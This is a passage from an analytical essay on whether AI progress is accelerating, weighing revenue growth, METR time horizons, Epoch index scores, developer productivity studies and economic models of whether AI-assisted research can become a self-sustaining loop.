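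We can check this explanation by holding each company's growth rate constant. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025. If OpenAI's $5.5 billion grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic's $1 billion grows tenfold, the total grows 4.5-fold, which is very close to the actual figure. The change in each company's share of revenue is therefore enough to explain the acceleration in 2025.

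The same method underestimates growth in 2026. Anthropic began the year with $9 billion of the two companies' combined $30 billion in revenue, so constant rates imply that the total would grow about 5.5-fold over the year. By August it had reached $105 billion, a rate of 7.5-fold a year. The method also predicts that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in late October, but Anthropic was already ahead by the end of March, with $30 billion of a combined total of about $55 billion. The predictions were wrong because Anthropic's own growth rate had risen. In the first quarter it grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold, which Todd thought unsustainable because there was not enough computing power to serve so many customers.

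He proposed watching whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year after becoming the larger company, or slow to OpenAI's rate because it could no longer gain market share. Later figures suggest that it has kept growing tenfold so far. If Anthropic had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.5-fold from the end of March, they would have had about $65 billion and $38 billion at the end of July. The reported figures are $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July and a little over $40 billion for OpenAI in August. After one abrupt jump, both companies seem to have returned to their earlier growth rates, and Anthropic now accounts for more than half of the total.

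Four months of rounded figures from press reports cannot establish a trend, and You and Bye warn against taking calculations over such short periods literally. The companies also count revenue differently. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own share. This makes Anthropic look larger by comparison and makes the crossover appear earlier.

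OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but only threefold the next year. You and Bye think the rapid growth of 2026 may likewise come from coding agents crossing a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, in which case it will slow unless AI crosses further thresholds. Growth must slow eventually, because even at threefold a year, the two companies' revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six years.

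## Is AI capability following one exponential, two, or an accelerating curve?

Faster growth in spending and chips doesn't prove that AI systems are improving faster. Measuring what the systems can do is a more direct test. The main public measures are METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time skilled people needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR therefore fits each model's results with a curve in which the probability of success falls as the logarithm of human time rises. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve gives a 50% chance of success.

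How fast the horizon is growing depends heavily on the start date.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | about 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Much of the difference comes from a year in which the horizon barely grew. GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 both had horizons of about four minutes. The horizon doubled every 150 days on average between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. If we start from Claude 3 Opus instead, the average is 100 days.

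The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January (Time Horizon 1.1), and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. The new tasks alone raised the estimated growth rate by about a quarter. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A correction of that size to the newest model's horizon would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by three or four days.

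The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exactly known, although some tasks had few successful attempts and others had none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would not change the doubling time if it multiplied all the human times by the same factor. ErnestScribbler could not test for an error that grows with task length. If METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, it has underestimated how long those tasks would take an ordinary expert, and the true trend is steeper.

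By mid-2026, the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours" and described measurements above that level as unreliable. Todd estimated about 40 hours from Mythos's score on Anthropic's index, but the longest task in METR's set takes a person 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that METR may measure models late or skip them, so the newest part of the record has gaps.

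In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

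### The Epoch index and the cyber tests

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. At Epoch's original conversion of 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, these rates correspond to a doubling every seven and a half months before April 2024 and every four months after it. The two measures therefore show a similar speedup, but they are not independent because they cover many of the same models.

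Since then the pace of public models has hardly changed. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

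These numbers are weak evidence of acceleration. The index rose at 11.5 points a year from o1, which scored 142.3 in December 2024, to GPT-5, and at 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra. But if GPT-5 had scored two points higher, the rates would have been 14.5 and 14. Two points is about seven weeks of progress, and no one knows a model's position on the index much more precisely than that.

The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the newest models performed above the earlier trend on its hacking tasks. It also estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, close to the rate implied by the ECI. Hacking is a narrow skill with a clear test of success, so a jump there is weaker evidence of general acceleration than a jump in the ECI would be.

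### One line, two lines or a curve

If AI progress followed a single exponential with random noise, models would fall on both sides of the trend line. The next table compares METR's measurements with a line extended from GPT-4 at the long-run doubling time of 207 days.

| Model | Released | Measured 50% horizon | Line from GPT-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1 |
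| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 38 minutes | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 66 minutes | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 95 minutes | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2 hours | 6 |

The gap widens with almost every model, which noise would not produce. The 2025 values predate the March correction, but lowering them by a fifth would not change the pattern. A single exponential at the old rate is therefore hard to defend.

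Two exponentials joined at a break in early 2024 fit better. On METR's scale, the horizon doubled every 91 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 97 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The growth rate was higher than before 2024 but didn't keep rising. The rapid expansion of reinforcement learning may have caused the faster growth. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown at the end of that expansion, but the ECI showed no sign of one by September 2026.

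We can't tell from a break like this which mechanism caused it. A sum of exponentials bends gradually, while a new training method can raise the growth rate immediately, but the trend afterwards is a straight line in both cases. Only a handful of leading models come out each year, so nobody can tell a bend that took three months from one that took twelve.

Supporters of a continuously accelerating curve can point to shrinking doubling times. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Todd reports a theoretical argument that many people find persuasive: an AI that can plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks lasting weeks should also manage tasks lasting months, so the horizon should eventually grow super-exponentially. A commenter on his essay objected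 that junior programmers who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't automatically lead a huge project for years.

AI progress has already fallen short of one steep curve, though a gentler one could still be right. The scenario *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid self-improvement, included a super-exponential line that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In August that year, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's figure for GPT-5 was 25 minutes, and another forum user, β-redex, called it strong evidence against that line. Opus 4.5, released in November, reached 27 minutes.

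A reanalysis by Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, makes the gentler curve more plausible. It re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed the easy range in 2024. If their horizon then kept doubling at the same speed on harder tasks, their underlying ability must have improved faster. The flat range also makes the standstill of 2023 more striking, because even a small improvement should have lengthened the horizon noticeably. But the ECI, which doesn't use human times, has risen steadily since 2024 and gives this acceleration little support.

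Some of the data look more like a jump than a change of slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that released models alone could fit a single step at Mythos on Anthropic's index. However, unreleased models also point to a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fits both a step and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

The time horizon for answers given without written reasoning also shows a jump. Forecasters with data from 2019 to April 2026 expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the tasks are nearly too easy for Astra, but even its lower end is above the forecast for 2028.

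More time would separate the readings, but less quickly than one might hope. Suppose we start from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026.

| Growth from February 2026 | February 2027 | February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to 207-day doublings | 41 hours | 140 hours |
| Steady four-month doublings | 96 hours | 770 hours |
| First doubling takes four months, each later one 10% less | 125 hours | 5,000 hours |

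After one year, the steady and accelerating paths differ by 30%, too little for current measurements to detect. After two years they differ more than sixfold, but measuring that difference would require tasks that take people hundreds of hours. Timing one person on a 500-hour task takes about three months of full-time work.

Forecasters can get earlier evidence by splitting the period since 2024 in half and comparing the slopes. The slopes should be equal if growth changed rate once and then held steady, but the second should be steeper if growth is accelerating. The result would be more convincing if it held on both the ECI and the time horizon and didn't depend on one model. To find the cause, forecasters would also need data on how fast reinforcement-learning compute grew and how much research AI systems were doing at the time.

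### Was AI's help already in the trend?

Even if a trend were measured perfectly, people could disagree about what produced it. In a 2025 exchange on the forum LessWrong, one participant expected help from AI to push progress above the existing trend. Another objected that this counted the same help twice, because engineers had been getting growing productivity boosts from AI for about two years. The trend already included those boosts, they argued, and would have been a slower exponential without AI. The reply was that AI had so far sped up progress by only a few percentage points, too little to detect in the data, but that the effect would become large if trends continued.

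Much of the exchange was about how much AI speeds up engineers' work. The objector knew research engineers who reported speed-ups of more than threefold. The forum user habryka, who programs most days on work that suits AI well, would have been extremely surprised by that figure and put his own speed-up at perhaps 1.5 times, or 2 times in a good week. The objector later explained that the threefold figure was for writing code, and that waiting for experiments had become the bottleneck. Others added that a threefold speed-up in engineering would speed up AI progress far less, because researchers do other work too and a large part of progress comes from more computing power.

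The two positions are closer than they seem, because in Jones's model research effort has to keep growing just to sustain a constant rate of progress. AI's help could therefore grow for years and only keep the trend straight. How much the trend depended on AI comes down to how fast that help was growing compared with the other inputs. If AI raised researchers' productivity by 5% over two years, it added about 2.5% a year to research effort, which is negligible when computing power is tripling every year. If productivity tripled over those two years, its growth rate was half that of computing power, and the trend already depended on AI. The small estimates look more credible for the period before 2025, because much of the threefold claim was about typing code.

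The trend alone can't settle this. If AI made overall progress 1.2 times as fast, a doubling time of 120 days would fall to 100, a smaller change than METR produced by revising its tasks. The ECI's steady rise up to September 2026 could mean that AI's help was still too small to register. AI's help may also have been growing while something else slowed, such as the expansion of reinforcement learning. In that case, extending the straight line assumes that the two effects will keep cancelling out.

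### What the vertical axis measures

These comparisons assume that equal distances on the chart represent equal improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this isn't true of any measure of AI capability. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is always the same increase in temperature, a point on a benchmark can be a trivial gain or an enormous one. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. On this view, it is meaningless to ask whether general capability is growing exponentially, though one can still ask whether a specific measure is.

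In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord makes the narrower claim that the choice of measure often affects whether growth is super-exponential, but often not whether it is singular (reaches infinity in finite time). For example, taking the logarithm of a quantity changes the shape of its curve, but if the quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm does too.

The exception is a measure, such as a time horizon, that can go to infinity while another measure stays finite. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of making a fatal error in each hour of work, and its developers cut that by two percentage points a year. The average time between failures rises from 10 hours to 12.5, 17, 25 and 50, and in the fifth year it becomes infinite. The error rate fell at a constant pace, and the system ended up perfectly reliable at one kind of work. Ord borrows the physics term "coordinate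 singularity" for this kind of infinity, which comes from the choice of measure. Early models of black holes had an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to show that it was an artefact of their coordinates.

Super-exponential growth in time horizons is poor evidence of a runaway loop. Ord points out that the duration of tasks becomes infinite, not the speed of research, so there is little reason to expect the time needed to build a successor to shrink. He also thinks progress may stall in fields where no one can check answers automatically, because much recent training relies on such checks. METR's new tasks give this some support. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch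 AI's own work, and none, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee.

The measured growth rate also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI agents' 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to these percentages gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would mean doubling every 19 months.

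The 80% figures are very rough, because they come from extending the curve far below the shortest tasks reported, and staff may have given the agents different work as the models improved. Still, Naam is right that horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's. His case for slower growth is strong at 80% but weak at 50%, where the doubling time of five months is close to METR's four.

### The S-curve objection

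Critics of AI forecasts often point out that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve. A coming plateau is hard to rule out because the early slowdown can be small. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10% of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than at the start, which could easily go unnoticed in AI data, yet the quantity can double only a little over three more times. With four-month doublings, AI could be within two years of a visible plateau even if the record so far looked almost exponential.

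Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, agrees that progress must eventually flatten but objects to expecting it to flatten now. United Nations forecasters have repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters have done the same for solar power growth. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's data and predicted that progress would soon flatten, but the next model was well above their curve. Alexander also shows that a long trend can consist of several S-curves. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, each of which reached its limit before a better one replaced it, until no one had reason to pay for another.

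Someone who predicts a plateau should say what will cause it and when. For people who don't claim to understand the causes, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend of unknown origin will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

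That calculation has the same weakness as the doubling times, because it depends on the start date. For the fast trend that began in April 2024, which was about two and a half years old in late 2026, the same rule gives about a 44% chance that it ends within two years. Lindy's law also doesn't predict the direction of the change, so the trend could end with growth speeding up.

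## How much AI speeds up research, and whether the loop sustains itself

A capability trend doesn't show how much of the progress came from AI's help, so researchers have tried to measure that help directly by comparing how people work with and without AI.

### Trials and surveys

The most rigorous trial is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on mature projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.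 The sample was small, the models are long out of date, and people who know a project that well may have less to gain from AI than most. The gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Neither result rules out a slowdown, because the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

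METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long any one task took.

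Surveys avoid the problem but rely on people's guesses. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The speed and value gains can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but adds little to the project.

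Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Respondents also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but overconfidence would produce a discrepancy in this direction.

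A third method uses records of AI sessions. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to read 5,305 sessions from seven METR staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff actually spent. METR treats these results as an upper bound because they cover only tasks for which people chose to use an agent, some of which they might never have done by hand.

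More code also doesn't mean proportionally more finished work. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study of fixes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. Counting every passing fix as finished would have overstated the agents' usable output about twofold.

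### From labour uplift to faster progress

On one reading in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a labour uplift of four means that a company would be indifferent between having AI and having no AI but technical staff who each did four hours' work in every hour. This is a demanding standard, and even meeting it would make AI progress much less than four times as fast.

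The first loss occurs within each researcher's job. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't speed up the other half, and that output depends on the product of the two kinds of work. Output per researcher then rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

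This answer barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If the two are complements, researchers will have moved from coding to whatever work is limiting their progress, so producing eight times as much code means that coding became about 23 times faster, at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If they are substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, researchers will have moved into coding, so coding only had to become 4.8 times faster. The uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. The effects nearly cancel because 8 is close to e², or 7.4, so the uplift would depend more on the elasticity if the increase in code were very different.

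Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In the 2025 trial, finished tasks contained 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines of code when developers could use AI. If he corrects for this with a central value of 1.83, and assumes that AI helps less with high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code they barely need because writing it has become easy or fun. But a speed-up of 1.3 times on the rest of the job would raise his first estimate to 3.2. He settles on an uplift of about 2.5.

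The second loss occurs because research also needs chips. An experiment that trains a model for a week takes a week however quickly someone wrote the code, and a team with three times as many ideas to test has a longer queue for the same machines. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. With the same compute, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research only 1.8 times, and doubling the pace of research takes an uplift of about 3.5.

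A third loss arises because better software is only one source of AI progress. Developers also train models on more chips and more data, and faster programming doesn't speed up the supply of chips. Suppose that each year software efficiency triples and training compute grows fivefold, and that capability depends on the product of the two. The next table shows how much faster capability would improve if AI sped up only the software progress.

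| Labour uplift | Speed-up of software research | Speed-up of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

On these assumptions, each researcher would have to get nearly ten times as much done to double the pace of AI progress. The same calculation may reconcile two seemingly contradictory estimates from Anthropic. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reports that the median estimate in a staff survey was that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, while Dario Amodei put the total speed-up in February 2026 at 15% to 20%. Doubling productivity gives a 19% speed-up in this calculation, so both figures could be right. But Amodei offered his as a loose personal estimate, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

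All these speed-ups are also temporary unless the uplift keeps growing, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose research effort has to triple each year for software to triple, and AI gives effort a one-off boost of 1.8 times. Software improves faster at first, but researchers reach the harder problems sooner, and the pace gradually returns to normal. In the end software is 1.8 times better than it would have been, which is about six months' progress.

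For software to keep improving at twice the old pace, research effort would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. If the extra growth came only from AI's help to researchers, the uplift AI gives them would have to rise about sevenfold every year. METR's respondents thought their uplift had risen from 1.3 to 2 in the year to March 2026, or about 1.5-fold. If uplift kept growing at that rate, software would improve about a fifth faster than at the old pace.

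### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether this help could keep accelerating AI progress by itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI's growth rate would keep rising even with a fixed number of people and chips. Their test multiplies three links in the loop:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

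The product is the strength of the loop. As with Burtsev's reproduction number, an improvement's effects grow each round if the strength is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

The returns to research are the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines human labour (L), compute for experiments (E) and the inference compute that runs AI researchers (K). Its growth rate is an average of theirs, weighted by each one's share of spending (S):

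g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

If companies spend efficiently, the last dollar buys the same progress whichever input it goes to, so spending shares are the right weights. The leading companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips have both roughly tripled each year, so g_R is also roughly a tripling per year, however spending is split between people and experiments. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year too, which gives returns of 1.

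Cunningham and colleagues leave inference compute out of this estimate because no company publishes how much of its spending goes to inference. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. How much this added to research effort depends on the share the agents reached. A rise from 0.05% of research spending to 5%, for example, would be the early stage of a composition effect and would add only about 5% to effort.

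The effect of better algorithms on capability is easier to estimate. Making algorithms ten times as efficient should help about as much as using ten times the training compute, which has added about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Given these two links, the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

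The actual figure appears to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. If AI's help grew fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56.

That estimate treats a self-reported fourfold uplift as a fourfold increase in research effort. But Cunningham and colleagues think the reported uplift is very likely too high, and they note that labour is only part of research. The next table repeats the calculation with lower uplifts and with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour.

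| Labour uplift over 16 ECI points | Strength if research were all labour | Strength with a weight of 0.55 on labour | How much stronger the second loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic staff) | 0.56 | 0.31 | 3 times |
| 2.8 (Kwa's first estimate) | 0.42 | 0.23 | 4 times |
| 2 (METR survey, highest median) | 0.28 | 0.15 | 6 times |
| 1.4 (METR survey, lowest median) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 13 times |

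Naam (2026) concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He draws on the same model, which gives a similar range for an uplift of about 1.5 to 2.5 when it accounts for experiments. He disagrees with Cunningham and colleagues more about how much AI helps now than about how the loop works. He still expects very rapid progress and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

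Naam also cites OpenAI's data on real research tasks as evidence of a weak loop. OpenAI's later figures, from March to October 2026, allow a rough check. Its agents' success rate doubled on tasks of two to four hours and rose 2.7-fold on those of four to eight hours. At its recent pace, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI would have gained nearly ten points over the same period. Even if research effort had grown in proportion to these success rates, each point would have added only 7% to 11% to it. The true contribution was presumably smaller, because people still did much of the work. This supports Naam's view, though these success rates don't measure how much more useful agents became on shorter or longer tasks.

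The result depends heavily on the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms, counting every stage of development, improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would double the returns and lower the threshold from 15% per ECI point to 7%, below their own estimate of 9%. The loop would then already sustain itself, unless one also discounts the fourfold uplift.

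The ECI's observed growth is a reason to prefer the lower figure. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the index should rise by about 18 points a year with threefold algorithmic progress and by 25 with tenfold. The observed rate is about 15.

The loop is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues expect each ECI point to add more to research than the last, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's code output was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 8 times two quarters later. Kwa's square-root rule implies that the uplift grew by about 4% per ECI point between February and late 2025 and by 8% per point in the following six months, assuming ECI rises 15 points a year. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, however, the uplift would have to grow by 32% per point to sustain the loop, which means quadrupling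 every four months.

A loop that can't sustain itself could still make progress much faster while companies keep adding people and chips. Suppose software would triple each year without AI's help and training compute grows fivefold a year. A loop with a strength of 0.15 would eventually make software improve about fivefold a year, and one with a strength of 0.31 about tenfold. Overall capability would improve 18% faster in the first case and 45% faster in the second. Since late 2024 the ECI's pace has changed too little to suggest a 45% acceleration, but an 18% one could easily go unnoticed. AI's help may also be too recent to have had its full effect.

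### Why Eth and Davidson's estimate is higher

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about the loop's strength in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimate r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For image recognition, their main case, they use Epoch AI's median of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

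These figures cover only efficiency gains. Eth and Davidson think r could be up to twice as high because other improvements, such as better fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training. They think new capabilities might double it again. Their estimate for r is about 1 to 4, which they lower to about 0.5 to 2 for a world where AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down after full automation depends on r. Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month. If r is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 8 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Even with this slowdown, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson think may be comparable to AI's recent progress from software and hardware together.

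Much of the gap between Eth and Davidson's estimate and the others arises because they cover different stages of automation. Eth and Davidson estimate how strong the loop would be once AI does all the work, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' 9% and Naam's multiple apply to a time when people still do much of it. The loop could therefore be weak today and strong after full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues' framework also covers full automation. They cite evidence that one more ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If research consisted only of AI labour, these figures and returns of 1 would give a loop strength between about 1 and 2, close to the upper part of Eth and Davidson's range. If experiments still had 45% of the weight, the loop strength would be between about 0.5 and 1.1. The agreement is only rough, because the estimate of an ECI point's worth is out of date and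 was made by dividing results from two separate studies. But the comparison shows that the sources differ less about a fully automated loop than their headline results suggest, and that experiments could decide whether it runs away.

### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

Epoch AI's estimates of r measure research effort by the number of researchers, but those researchers also had a growing supply of chips for experiments. Suppose that software triples each year while the number of researchers grows 1.5-fold and experiment compute triples. If all the progress is attributed to researchers, r is ln 3 / ln 1.5, or 2.7, and full automation leads to runaway growth. If experiment compute instead has a weight of 0.45 and researchers 0.55, research effort doubles each year, and the returns to it are only 1.5. Once the supply of chips stops growing, extra AI labour raises effort only with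 a weight of 0.55, so the strength of the loop falls to 0.84. Because this is below 1, growth would fizzle out, even though the historical data are the same.

Both weights would change as AI labour became abundant. If AI labour can substitute for experiments, its weight rises towards 1 and the loop's strength towards 1.5. If the two are complements, labour's weight falls towards zero and the loop stalls, however many AI researchers there are.

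Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect substitution. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments may replace many large ones. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before a run begins, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and focus on work that needs less compute, such as improving the software that surrounds a model. Most importantly, better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If an experiment needs half as much compute as before, the same chips can run twice as many.

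That last argument works only if experiments can stay the same size. If researchers must test ideas on models close to the frontier, they will use the compute they save to run larger experiments, not more of them. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows with the size of training runs. They cite Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some of the best ideas may therefore help only in large models, where testing them takes more compute, and progress at a fixed scale may run out sooner than we would expect from the historical record.

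A plausible reply is that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they would look for methods that make better use of them, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested whether such a search could succeed for long.

Direct evidence on substitution is scarce. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but the paper describes their findings as inconclusive. A more concrete case is a contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, human work there costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. AI agents find their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stops after a few thousand dollars of computing per run. The agents'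 curve comes from a single run on a narrow task, and later models may do better. Still, it suggests that more AI labour of the same quality doesn't yet produce steady progress, even on a problem where experiments are cheap and success is easy to measure.

AI may also speed up some parts of research but not others, which would produce bursts of progress. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the compute for that process to nearly zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress might look explosive until it neared that limit, then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and smaller ones in designing new architectures, where testing an idea is expensive.

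## What has been observed inside AI companies

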